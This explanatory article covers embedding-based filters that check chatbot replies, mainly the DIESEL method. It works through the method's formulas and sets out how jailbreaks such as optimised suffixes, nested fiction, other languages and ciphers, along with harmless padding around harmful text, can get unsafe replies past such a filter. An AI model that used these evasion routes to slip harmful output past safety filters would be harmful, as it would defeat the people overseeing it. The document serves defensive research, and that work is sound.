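# Embedding-based response filters under jailbreak attack

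## Background on jailbreaks, embeddings and response filters

An embedding-based response filter turns a chatbot's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and blocks or changes the reply when that vector lies too close to forbidden content. Developers add these filters to models already trained against harmful answers because people keep finding jailbreak prompts, which get a model to answer a request it learned to refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "guardrail" to mean any external mechanism that monitors a model's inputs or outputs. A response filter is a guardrail that works on the reply, either while the model is writing it or afterwards.

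### How a model writes a reply, and what a jailbreak changes

A conversational model is a language model tuned to answer users in dialogue. It produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the whole text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus the reply up to that point, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

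P(next token | text so far) = softmax(f(text so far)),

where f is the model. A sampling rule picks one token on the basis of these probabilities, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. As Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DIESEL*, the loop stops when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The prompt therefore affects every token of the reply, and so do the reply's own opening words. A reply that starts with an apology will probably go on to refuse.

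Refusal training changes a model's token probabilities. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) describes the usual sequence as pre-training on a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then safety alignment, which is meant to make the model refuse dangerous questions. Alignment often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. After alignment, when the model receives a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal are far more probable than those that begin an answer, but the training does not reliably remove the model's ability to give that answer.

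A jailbreak prompt leaves the model's parameters alone and changes the text that they operate on. Wang and colleagues put the attacker's aim formally. For a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for the prompt P that maximises

Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True],

where R is a reply that the model generates from P, and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether R fulfils G. The probability is there because the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs.

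Jailbreaks can greatly increase the share of harmful requests that get unsafe replies. Atil and colleagues put 200 harmful requests in English to several models, first plainly and then under two kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 4% of the plain requests and to 61% of the same requests recast as formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 11.5% to 99% under a prompt optimised to make replies open with agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to only 6% and 0% of the English requests under the two attacks, but to 44% when the optimised prompt was in Turkish. Refusal training evidently covers some ways of asking much better than others, so a filter has to catch the unsafe replies that get through.

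### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. A program called an encoder computes it, and this is usually a separate model much smaller than the chatbot. Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, even when the wording differs. "The central bank raised interest rates" and "Borrowing just became more expensive" share no words, but a good encoder should place them close together.

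The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (3, 4) and (30, 40), which point the same way, score 1. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

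The similarity score for two texts depends on how the developers trained the encoder, and the typical score for unrelated texts differs from one encoder to another. A score of 0.96 therefore does not mean that two texts share 96% of their meaning. Anyone who builds a filter on similarity has to find out by experiment which values to flag.

### From a similarity to a decision

A filter uses a threshold to turn a similarity score into a decision to block or allow a reply. Suppose a filter blocks every reply whose similarity to the phrase "violent crime" exceeds 0.5. A blunt set of instructions for an assault scores 0.62, a school essay on the history of policing scores 0.55, and a more obliquely worded set of instructions scores 0.45. The filter correctly blocks the blunt instructions, but it also blocks the essay, which is a false alarm, and allows the oblique instructions, which is a missed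 unsafe reply. Raising the threshold to 0.6 allows the essay but still misses the oblique instructions. Lowering it to 0.4 blocks both sets of instructions but also the essay. No threshold sorts all three replies correctly, because the harmless essay scores between the two harmful replies, so the filter would need a better score.

Every filter faces a tradeoff between missing harmful requests and flagging harmless ones, whether or not it uses embeddings. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six existing filters, none of them based on similarity to a concept list, on 417 harmful requests without any jailbreak and 417 harmless requests on matching topics. OpenAI's moderation service missed 23% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, missed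 4% and flagged 6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 1% and flagged 14%. PromptGuard, another Meta classifier, missed none of the harmful requests but flagged every harmless one. Many of the false alarms came from words such as "bomb" in historical or medical questions.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when few requests are harmful. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a filter with Llama Guard's rates catches 96 of them and flags about 6,000 harmless ones. This overstates the problem for Llama Guard, since Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and ordinary users mostly ask about other things. Because false alarms can add up this way, operators tend to fix the false alarm rate first and then see how much protection the filter can provide at that rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic,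 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 50 in 100,000, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it would be harder to keep the rate this low for a filter that also had to cover fraud, harassment and self-harm.

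### Where a filter can act

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they intervene before the model receives the prompt, during generation, or after the reply is complete. Xin and colleagues write a system that filters both the prompt P and the reply as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides defences more finely, into six stages, because it counts training as a defence and separates blocking a prompt from rewriting it, and blocking a reply from revising it.

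Checking the prompt saves compute because a blocked request never reaches the large model. Checking the finished reply, as output filters do, uses more information. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that these filters can catch harm behind an innocent-looking prompt, but only after the model has finished writing.

The delay is avoidable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of Anthropic's newer system, the output classifier already checked the reply as it streamed out. Some filters that act during generation examine the model's internal computations, which requires access to the model itself. Others pass only the text written so far to an outside tool. Ganon and colleagues' method, DIESEL, does this with a small encoder and uses the result to influence which token comes next.

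An attacker can write the prompt in any way, including as fiction, as code, in a language with weak refusal training, or with a string of nonsense attached. A filter on the prompt has to anticipate all of these. But the attack only works if the reply contains the harmful content, and harmful instructions should look much alike whatever prompt produced them. A filter that takes only the reply as input is therefore not exposed to the prompt's wording. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a system with an output filter as successful only if the filter allows the reply and the judge finds that the same reply fulfils the harmful goal. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) adds that the same guard model can pass a prompt as safe and then correctly flag the exchange once it has the reply as well.

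The weakness in this argument is that the prompt also shapes the reply. An attacker who can make a model answer can often make it answer in a form that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found fewer than half as many serious breaches per attack query when their classifier received the prompt as well as the reply. The size of the gain is uncertain because the counts were small, 2 breaches against 13, and the better system also used a larger model to check the replies. Some gain makes sense, since leaving out the prompt deprives a filter of context as well as shielding it from the attacker's wording.

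### Three designs

The simplest design compares the reply with a written concept list, a set of phrases that name unwanted content. An encoder E turns each phrase r and the reply into vectors, and the filter acts when the highest similarity to any phrase exceeds a threshold t:

max over r of cos(E(reply), E(r)) > t.

DIESEL counts as an embedding-based response filter, although it mostly changes which tokens the model chooses and only sometimes ends the reply. It is attractive because it requires no training, and a moderator can exclude a new subject by adding a phrase in plain language.

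Another design keeps the encoder and replaces the list with a trained classifier. Developers collect replies that a judge has labelled safe or unsafe, compute their embeddings, and fit a boundary between the two groups. In the simplest case, the filter blocks a reply when w · E(reply) + b > 0, with weights w and constant b learned from the examples. Atil and colleagues built this type of filter by adding one or two small layers to an existing encoder. They had noticed that the embeddings of a safe and an unsafe reply are usually further apart than those of two replies of the same kind.

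The two designs are similar. If all vectors have length 1, comparing a reply with a single concept is also a linear test, with the concept's vector in place of w. The main difference is that a person chooses the concept's vector by writing a phrase, while the classifier learns w from data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a trained classifier with plain distances to prototypes, which are reference points in the embedding space. On two benchmarks, accuracy was only 0.30 percentage points lower with the distances, and on a third the gap was 1.76 points. The researchers had first fine-tuned the embeddings to separate harmful from harmless examples, so the result is weak evidence about an off-the-shelf encoder, which is what DIESEL uses.

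The remaining design uses a probe instead of a separate encoder. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. Cunningham and colleagues use one to screen all traffic, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that internal representations can be used to detect jailbreak prompts across several model families. A probe needs access to the hidden states, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API generally cannot add one.

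### Latent Guard, an earlier concept filter for images

Checking text against a list of concepts in embedding space had already appeared in image generation. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) designed *Latent Guard* to improve on the word blacklists that some image services use, which a synonym can defeat. It compares the user's prompt with each blacklisted concept and blocks the prompt if it is too close to any of them. Unlike DIESEL, it includes a trained component, a small layer on top of the image generator's text encoder. Training moves the embedding of a prompt such as "a man gets murdered" closer to the concept "murder" and moves that of a near-identical harmless sentence further away. Operators can still edit the list without retraining.

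That layer improved accuracy considerably in tests. On a balanced set of safe and unsafe prompts, where guessing would be right half the time, Latent Guard classified 86.8% correctly when the unsafe prompts contained the listed words and 82.8% when synonyms replaced them. Similarity from the encoder CLIP, without the extra training, scored 62.8% and 55.7%, while a plain word blacklist scored 80.5% and 54.9%. Latent Guard's accuracy also depended on its concept list. On a separate dataset of unsafe image prompts, it fell from 79.4% to 54.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts.

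Latent Guard also scored 82.9% on adversarial prompts, in which an optimiser had replaced the listed word with other text. A large language model asked directly whether the prompts were unsafe scored slightly higher, at 86.7%. The optimiser aimed to keep the altered prompt close to the original in the text encoder, but did not try to evade Latent Guard's own layer. Latent Guard also checks prompts, which the attacker writes, rather than replies. These figures therefore cannot be assumed to apply to filters on a chatbot's replies.

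### Measuring whether a filter works

The standard yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Ganon and colleagues define it as

ASR = number of unsafe replies / number of requests put to the model.

If 100 harmful requests under a given jailbreak produce 60 unsafe replies without a filter and 15 with one, the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen from 60% to 15%. An ASR of 5% with a filter is a large improvement if the attack succeeded 90% of the time without it, but almost none if the model was already refusing 94% of the requests. The ASR differs from the share of attempts that get past the filter, which Wang and colleagues report separately, because an attempt can pass the filter and still end in a harmless reply.

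Papers use different criteria for a successful attack, so their ASRs cannot be compared directly. Ganon and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, and count a reply as unsafe if it falls into any of 14 hazard categories. Cunningham and colleagues are stricter and require a reply to satisfy at least half as many points on a grading rubric as the answer of a model without safeguards. A vague but unpleasant paragraph could meet the first criterion but not the second.

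The ASR also doesn't measure how a filter affects harmless requests. A filter that blocked every reply would reduce it to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the false alarm rate on harmless requests and the extra delay, which is the response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it. If a filter alters replies as the model writes them, its effect on the quality of ordinary answers also needs to be measured. Embedding-based filters should be judged on how much they lower the ASR, against which attacks, and how much they degrade service for users who aren't attempting a jailbreak.

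## How DIESEL steers a reply away from listed concepts

Each time a conversational model is about to add a token to its reply, DIESEL takes the few most probable tokens and measures how close each would bring the reply to a written list of unwanted concepts. It may then choose a less probable token because it keeps the reply further from the list. If every candidate would bring the reply too close, DIESEL drops the reply and returns a refusal.

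### Choosing one token

DIESEL's default concept list combines three lists with 65 entries in all: 42 short phrases such as "Fraud" and "Malware", 11 descriptions from OpenAI's moderation categories, and 12 longer ones from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The encoder turns each entry into a vector once, before any conversation, and DIESEL reuses the stored vectors.

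At each step, the model computes a probability P for every possible next token as usual. DIESEL keeps the k most probable tokens, five by default. It appends each one to a copy of the reply so far, and the encoder embeds the resulting texts. If the reply so far is "Here is a recipe for", the five texts might end in "bread", "soup", "a", "the" and "chicken".

DIESEL then computes a safety score γ for each candidate token x:

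γ(x) = 1 − max over r of cos(E(reply so far + x), E(r)),

where E is the encoder and r runs over the concept list. If the closest phrase on the list has a similarity of 0.3 to the text, γ is 0.7. Only the closest phrase matters, so a text with a similarity of 0.3 to twenty phrases also scores 0.7. Adding a phrase to the list can lower the γ of a given text but never raise it.

Before choosing a token, DIESEL compares the highest of the five safety scores with the cutoff τ, which is 0.6 by default. If the highest score is below τ, DIESEL stops generating and the user receives "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide harmful content." At the default cutoff, this happens when every candidate token would give the reply a similarity above 0.4 to at least one listed concept.

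If at least one candidate reaches the cutoff, DIESEL reranks all five by a combined score:

S(x) = P(x) + α · d · γ(x),

d = highest γ − lowest γ.

Here α is a fixed weight, 15 by default, and d is the spread of the safety scores across the five candidates. DIESEL adds the token with the highest S to the reply, then repeats the procedure for the next position.

The factor d gives the safety scores more weight when one candidate is much closer to the listed concepts than another. If the five candidates have nearly the same γ, d is close to 0 and the model's own probabilities determine the choice. S is used only for ranking and can be well above 1.

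DIESEL also removes randomness from the choice of token. An ordinary chatbot samples its tokens, so one with a probability of 0.2 may still enter the reply. Ganon and colleagues sampled this way for their unprotected replies, but their algorithm for DIESEL always takes the token with the highest S, which is the most probable token when d is 0. A reply under DIESEL can therefore differ from an unprotected one even where the concept list had no influence.

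DIESEL runs the encoder five times for each new token, so a 300-token reply requires 1,500 embeddings. This is practical because the encoder has about 24 million parameters, roughly 0.34% as many as a 7-billion-parameter conversational model.

### What the encoder receives

DIESEL never embeds the user's prompt, so an attacker can change γ only by getting the model to write different words.

At the start of a reply, the first five texts the encoder receives are single tokens, perhaps "Sure", "I" or "Here", and none of these resembles a listed concept. The agreeable openings that many jailbreak prompts aim for will therefore usually pass. Ganon and colleagues print six example replies to harmful requests that contained an optimised string of text, and all six still begin with "Sure, here" when DIESEL is running.

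Steered replies continue in different ways. When asked for a racist website, Mistral, one of the tested models, offered a website "that promotes unity and respect for all". Vicuna, another tested model, was asked how to build a bomb and offered to explain how to construct a time machine. Another reply was about to describe a speech as using hate speech but ended after the letters "hat". The end marker was presumably among the five candidates at that point. Because it adds no words, ending the text there would have scored better than completing "hate". A fourth reply broke off into a placeholder for sentences still to be written. These replies are safer than the unprotected ones, but some of them hardly answer the request.

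The strictness of a 0.6 cutoff depends on the encoder, which the company Mixedbread trained for English retrieval (matching search queries to documents). Mixedbread's announcement of the encoder, *Every Byte Matters* (2024), lists 22.7 million parameters, slightly below DIESEL's figure, and vectors of 384 numbers. It also gives sample similarities between the question "What are the best ingredients for sourdough bread?" and each of four sentences about baking. The last column converts them to DIESEL's scale, as if the question were the only entry on the concept list.

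| Sentence compared with the question | Similarity | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Good croissants depend on good butter | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| The bakery is in the middle of the city | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| The bakery's sourdough uses a 100-year-old starter | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Steps for making a sourdough loaf | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With the default cutoff, DIESEL would stop the recipe and narrowly allow the sentence about the starter. The four sentences about bread suggest that a text has to be quite directly about a listed subject before the cutoff applies, but they are too few to calibrate it, especially as many entries on the real list are single words.

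### When a safer token beats a more probable one

A jailbreak prompt raises the probability of the tokens that lead to a harmful answer, so DIESEL's protection depends on how large a probability advantage its safety term can overcome. Ganon and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but it follows from their formula in a few lines.

Call the harmful token h and the harmless one s, and let g = P(h) − P(s) be the gap between their probabilities. The harmless token scores higher when

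P(s) + α · d · γ(s) > P(h) + α · d · γ(h),

which rearranges to

α · d · (γ(s) − γ(h)) > g.

The difference γ(s) − γ(h) cannot be larger than d, because d is the spread across all five candidates. The left side is therefore at most α · d², and reranking can overturn a gap g only if

α · d² > g.

If s has the highest safety score of the five and h has the lowest, the condition is also sufficient for s to outscore h. Otherwise it is only necessary, and s needs a larger spread than the condition requires.

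At the default α = 15, the largest gaps that reranking can overturn are these:

| Spread d | α · d² |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.26 | 1.01 |

DIESEL uses the spread d both as the weight on safety and as the difference between the two tokens' safety scores, so halving d cuts the probability gap that DIESEL can overcome to a quarter. If the harmful token's probability is near 1 and the harmless token's is near 0, d must exceed √(1/15), or about 0.26, for DIESEL to choose the harmless token.

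The similarities in the baking example span 0.39, from the remark about croissants to the sourdough recipe. Here the texts differ only in their last token, yet their similarities span 0.26, two thirds of that range. One token can make that much difference in a short reply, where "a website that promotes racism" and "a website that promotes unity" differ in one word and mean opposite things. This seems much less likely at the end of a long paragraph.

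A defender should also expect gaps near 1. Ganon and colleagues note that jailbreaks can push the probability of the top token towards 1, so they argue for always keeping five candidates so that a safer token remains available. But under a strong attack, that token is chosen only if the spread is large.

Reranking also doesn't account for how harmful the candidates are in absolute terms. Adding 0.2 to all five safety scores leaves d and every difference unchanged, so the same token still ranks first. If all five candidates are about equally harmful, reranking does nothing and DIESEL relies entirely on the cutoff.

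### Two invented cases

Suppose a jailbreak has given a harmful token a probability of 0.95, and the next most probable token is harmless, with a probability of 0.03. The other three candidates share the remaining 0.02, and their safety scores lie between those of the first two. The gap g between the top two probabilities is 0.92.

Take a short reply in which the choice of token changes the meaning a lot. The harmful token has γ = 0.45 and the harmless one γ = 0.75, so d = 0.30 and α · d = 4.5. The combined scores are

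harmful: 0.95 + 4.5 × 0.45 = 2.975,

harmless: 0.03 + 4.5 × 0.75 = 3.405.

DIESEL selects the harmless token, although the model gave the other token more than thirty times the probability. This agrees with the condition, since α · d² = 1.35 exceeds 0.92.

Now keep the probabilities but bring the safety scores closer together, with γ = 0.57 for the harmful token and 0.62 for the harmless one. The spread falls to 0.05 and α · d to 0.75:

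harmful: 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.57 ≈ 1.38,

harmless: 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50.

The harmful token easily scores highest because α · d² is only about 0.04. The cutoff τ doesn't block it either, because DIESEL compares τ with the best safety score among the candidates, here 0.62, not with the harmful token's own safety score of 0.57, which is below the cutoff.

The protection may take effect only one token late, though. At the next position, all five texts contain the harmful token. If none of their scores gets back up to 0.6, generation stops and the refusal replaces the whole reply. If one does, the model keeps writing, regardless of which token reranking selects. A late stop would also be a problem for a service that streams replies, because the user would already have read everything before it.

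The same arithmetic applies to harmless replies. Suppose a model answering a history question gives "war" a probability of 0.6 and "conflict" 0.3. If their safety scores are 0.55 and 0.70, the lowest and highest of the five, then α · d² is about 0.34. This exceeds the 0.3 gap between their probabilities, so DIESEL writes "conflict", a change the reader would probably never notice. The effect on answer quality, which Ganon and colleagues measured on standard benchmarks, depends on how often such substitutions happen and whether they change the meaning.

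A third candidate can change which of two tokens wins. Suppose a harmful token has P = 0.55 and γ = 0.57, a harmless one has P = 0.35 and γ = 0.62, and these are the lowest and highest safety scores among the candidates. The harmful token wins. If an improbable but much more harmful token, with γ = 0.30, replaces one of the other candidates, the spread in safety scores rises from 0.05 to 0.32. The harmless token's advantage on safety then rises from about 0.04 to 0.24, which exceeds the 0.20 gap in P, so the harmless token wins. The very harmful token has no chance of winning, but it increases the weight on safety for the other candidates.

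### An earlier formula

DIESEL originally put much more weight on small differences in similarity. In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, Ganon and colleagues used

S(x) = (1 − α) · P(x) + α · γ(x), with α = 0.98,

and defined γ as half of its present value. There was no factor d and no cutoff, and the encoder was a slightly larger one with about 33 million parameters.

Under that rule, a harmless token could overcome a probability gap of 1 if its similarity to the list was about 0.04 lower, compared with 0.26 under the published rule. With the same five candidates, the old formula would have picked the harmless token in the close case above, by 0.304 to 0.298.

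However, the harmless token would often have been missing from the candidates. The first version chose them by nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, 0.9 in the tests. If a jailbreak raises one token's probability to 0.95, that token is the only candidate and there is nothing to rerank. The published paper gives this as a reason for taking a fixed number of candidates instead.

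The published version therefore always has alternatives to choose from, but it gives them little weight when the safety scores are close. Ganon and colleagues defend the factor d as a way to preserve the model's natural wording where the candidates hardly differ in safety. That seems reasonable for ordinary use, because under the old rule a difference of 0.04, which could easily be noise in the encoder, was enough to override almost any preference of the model. Under a jailbreak attack, however, d also leaves the most probable token in place whenever the spread in safety scores is small.

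### Why the spread shrinks as the reply grows

The spread d tends to fall as a reply gets longer, because the five texts differ only in their last token. They share 80% of their tokens at the fifth token and 99% at the hundredth.

How fast d falls depends on how the encoder combines tokens into one vector. The encoder's model card, Mixedbread's *mxbai-embed-xsmall-v1*, gives average pooling as the method: the encoder computes a vector for each token in the text, and the embedding is their mean. Ganon and colleagues don't state how they pooled the vectors, but an off-the-shelf encoder would normally come with this setting. If a reply of n tokens has the mean m, and the next token has the vector v, the new mean is

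(n · m + v) / (n + 1) = m + (v − m) / (n + 1).

The new token thus moves the mean by only 1/(n + 1) of the distance between them.

An example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect on reranking. Let the forbidden concept be (1, 0) and the mean of the reply so far be (0.28, 0.96), which has a similarity of 0.28 to the concept. The harmful candidate is (1, 0), identical to the concept, and the harmless one is (0, 1), perpendicular to it. These are about as different as two candidates are likely to be.

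If the reply already has 4 tokens, adding the harmful token gives a similarity of 0.48 and adding the harmless one gives 0.23. The spread is 0.26 and α · d² is very close to 1, so DIESEL could overturn almost any gap. If the reply already has 49 tokens, the similarities are 0.299 and 0.275, the spread is 0.024, and α · d² is below 0.01. Ten times as much text makes the spread about a tenth as large and the gap that DIESEL can overturn about a hundredth as large.

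A real encoder processes the whole text together, so a new token also changes the vectors of the tokens before it. A word that reverses the meaning of a sentence can therefore move the embedding further than its share of the average would suggest. The shrinkage is thus a tendency with exceptions, and Ganon and colleagues do not report how d changes as a reply gets longer. Plotting d against reply length would be easy and would show how much of DIESEL's effect comes from the opening words.

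According to Mixedbread, the encoder accepts up to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. Most chatbot replies are shorter than that, so the input limit is not the problem. If a reply were longer, the software would probably cut off the end of the text. All five candidates would then have the same embedding, d would be 0, and DIESEL would pick the most probable token.

Ganon and colleagues acknowledged a related difficulty in the first version of the paper, which is that similarity becomes harder for the encoder to measure as the reply gets longer. They argued that this matters little because they had observed that later tokens tend to follow the general direction a reply has already taken. The published version does not repeat the point.

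One early substitution can redirect everything the model writes after it. In the website example, the model wrote "unity", then invented a title, a logo and a tagline about embracing diversity. DIESEL did not have to override the model at every word, because a racist website was no longer the likely continuation after "unity". Reranking is strongest within the first dozen or so tokens. Jailbroken replies often put their most recognisable harmful words there because they begin by restating the request, as all six of the unprotected examples do.

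But early words also set the direction of a reply when DIESEL fails to change them. One of the six examples is a request for instructions to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that can overload websites. The excerpt with DIESEL running restates the whole request and is identical to the one without it, even though "Cyber Crimes" and "Hacking" are on the short list and the MLCommons descriptions mention denial of service attacks. Generation didn't stop, so if the run used the default settings, at least one candidate at every step of the excerpt must have had a similarity of 0.4 or less to all 65 entries. After such an opening, the probable continuations are the instructions, and the spread gets smaller with every sentence.

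The cutoff does not weaken in the same way, because it depends on the level of γ rather than on differences between candidates. It works the same at the thousandth token as at the tenth. Late in a long reply, DIESEL is in effect a threshold filter that checks the text after every token. A long reply can still stay above the cutoff if enough harmless text surrounds the harmful part.

### Tokens that DIESEL cannot take back

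DIESEL cannot remove a token once it has added it to the reply. Ganon and colleagues give this as a limitation because a token that looks safe when DIESEL chooses it may later become part of an unsafe sentence.

The bomb request shows how this can happen. The words "here are detailed instructions on how to construct a" could be followed by "bookshelf", and they are not especially close to anything on the concept list. By the time a dangerous noun is among the candidates, the sentence needs a noun, and DIESEL can only choose from the model's five most probable candidates. In the published example, one of them led to "time machine". Under a stronger jailbreak, all five could be names of weapons. If they pass the cutoff and differ enough in γ, reranking would then select the one least similar to the list, which might just be the least familiar name, because the formula cannot distinguish a euphemism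 from a harmless substitute.

A search that looks ahead would reduce the problem. Beam search, for example, keeps several unfinished replies going and compares them after more tokens, so it can abandon one that turns out badly. Ganon and colleagues decided against this because of the extra computation, and rely on the cutoff to end replies that have gone wrong. They describe the cutoff as a heuristic and concede that it can end a reply that still had a safe continuation. This could easily happen with a sensitive subject. A lesson on the history of chemical weapons might come close to a listed concept in its second sentence and move away in its third, but DIESEL would have ended the reply before the third.

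### RAIN and SafeDecoding

Two earlier methods, RAIN and SafeDecoding, also change which tokens a model writes, but without a concept list. As Ganon and colleagues describe it, RAIN searches a tree of possible continuations and has the model assess the safety of its own text. If the model judges a continuation harmful, RAIN lowers that continuation's probability, rewinds to take back the words, and tries another. The repeated search makes RAIN far slower than DIESEL, and RAIN also relies on the judgement of the model that the jailbreak is manipulating. SafeDecoding adds an expert model fine-tuned on safety data and ranks tokens by combining the two models' probabilities. It needs no search, but someone has to train the expert, and might have to retrain it if the definition of unsafe content changes, whereas DIESEL would only need an edit to its list.

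## Which jailbreak scenarios are used in the tests

For testing a response filter, it is more useful to sort jailbreaks by the reply they produce than by how the attacker builds the prompt, which is how researchers usually sort them. DIESEL's encoder, for example, never receives the prompt, so a nonsense string and a long persuasive prompt are the same test for it if both make the model write the same plain instructions. A prompt that makes the model answer in a cipher is a different test because the encoder receives a different kind of text.

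### Plain harmful text

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL against four jailbreak attacks, three of which should mostly elicit responses in ordinary English prose. One of these three is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix of seemingly random tokens to the harmful request. An optimiser with access to the model's parameters chooses the tokens to make the model likely to begin its response by agreeing.

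In the DIESEL tests, a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts made of improbable word sequences, stopped GCG completely on all three chat models. A response filter can't use GCG's nonsense text as a clue because that text stays in the prompt, but the reply is easier to embed than the prompt because it typically restates the request in normal words. Even so, a GCG reply can be partly fictional. Without a defence, Llama 3 answered one GCG prompt by offering a "secure and ethical identity theft" for a fictional character.

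AutoDAN, from Zhu and colleagues, also optimises text but keeps it readable, which makes the prompt harder to spot by its wording. The reply should again be plain text. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence that adjusts the model's internal computations, also reports results for "AutoDAN", but that is a different attack by another group.

In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined a template of rules with an optimised suffix. The rules forbid the usual wording of a refusal, and a random search finds a suffix that makes the reply likely to start with "Sure". The model then gives plain instructions, sometimes with a lot of padding. Atil and colleagues print a reply in Turkish from Claude Sonnet 4 under this attack. It lists steps for disabling the tracker on a rental scooter, surrounded by assurances that everything is fictional, hypothetical and for research.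 These assurances count towards the embedding like any other words, even though a human reader can ignore them.

### The column headed "Adaptive"

Ganon and colleagues label the Andriushchenko attack's results "Adaptive", a word from the original paper's title. The attack adapts to the target model by optimising a suffix that makes that model more likely to agree, without taking DIESEL's encoder, concept list or cutoff into account. This differs from the usual meaning in work on defences, where an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

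Ganon and colleagues state that they used attacks that were already public and devised no new ones. All four scenarios are therefore static tests of the filter. A low ASR under "Adaptive" is evidence that DIESEL can help when a strong attack has defeated a model's refusal training, but not that it can stop an attacker who is trying to get past DIESEL itself.

The attack isn't always tailored to the model either. Atil and colleagues used a prompt optimised for GPT-4o on all six of their models, relying on the original paper's claim that such prompts transfer well.

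### Fiction and role-play

The fourth attack on DIESEL, DeepInception, uses a fixed template that asks for a story with other stories nested inside it and gives the harmful request to the characters. Other template attacks assign the model a persona, such as an assistant without rules. A persona doesn't have to change the reply much, since the model can play the part and still write plain instructions. Nested fiction should change the reply more, because the harmful steps appear in dialogue or narration among descriptions of scenes and people.

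A small calculation shows how much the surrounding story can matter. Suppose an encoder averages the vectors of a reply's two parts, and both vectors have length 1. The harmful part has a similarity of 0.6 to a listed concept, the story has 0.1, and the parts have 0.3 to each other. If the story makes up three quarters of the reply, the similarity of the whole reply to the concept is

(0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) / √(0.25² + 0.75² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26.

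The safety score γ is 0.40 for the harmful part alone but 0.74 for the whole reply, so the reply passes DIESEL's cutoff of 0.6 even though it contains the same instructions. DIESEL checks the text after every token, so it could still stop this reply if the harmful part came first.

### Formal logic and other languages

For the logic attack, Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini convert each request into a logical expression, and told the target model that the task concerned formal semantics. The reply may look ordinary even though the prompt is strange, because a model that fulfils the request still has to state what to do, presumably in prose, perhaps with some symbols and an academic tone. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took the framing literally and explained how to read the formula, which is harmless.

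A prompt in another language usually gets a reply in that language. A filter can handle such a reply only if its encoder places, for example, a Bengali sentence about explosives near the English phrase "Explosive Materials". Developers train multilingual encoders to do this, but DIESEL's encoder is an English retrieval model. An operator could translate the concept list, but this helps only if the encoder represents the other language well. Replies can also mix languages, as Atil and colleagues noticed in some of GPT-4o's unsafe answers to Turkish prompts.

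### Ciphers and program code

An attacker can hide a request from a prompt filter by encoding it, for example with a Caesar cipher or Base64. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so "bread" shifted by one becomes "csfbe". Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, turns the same word into "YnJlYWQ=". If the model decodes the request and answers in English, a response filter receives the answer as normal text.

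An encoded reply is much harder for the filter to catch. The encoder receives fragments of letters that resemble nothing on the concept list, so the similarity will probably be the same as for unrelated text, however harmful the message is. The user can then quickly decode the reply.

Cipher prompts ask the model to decode a hidden instruction and answer it, so they only work on models that can handle the code. When Dang and colleagues tested these prompts without a defence, they succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but only 1% to 9% of the time against nine other models. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the nine include both smaller and larger models, some from the same families. Testing only two or three models therefore gives a poor estimate of how dangerous ciphers are in general.

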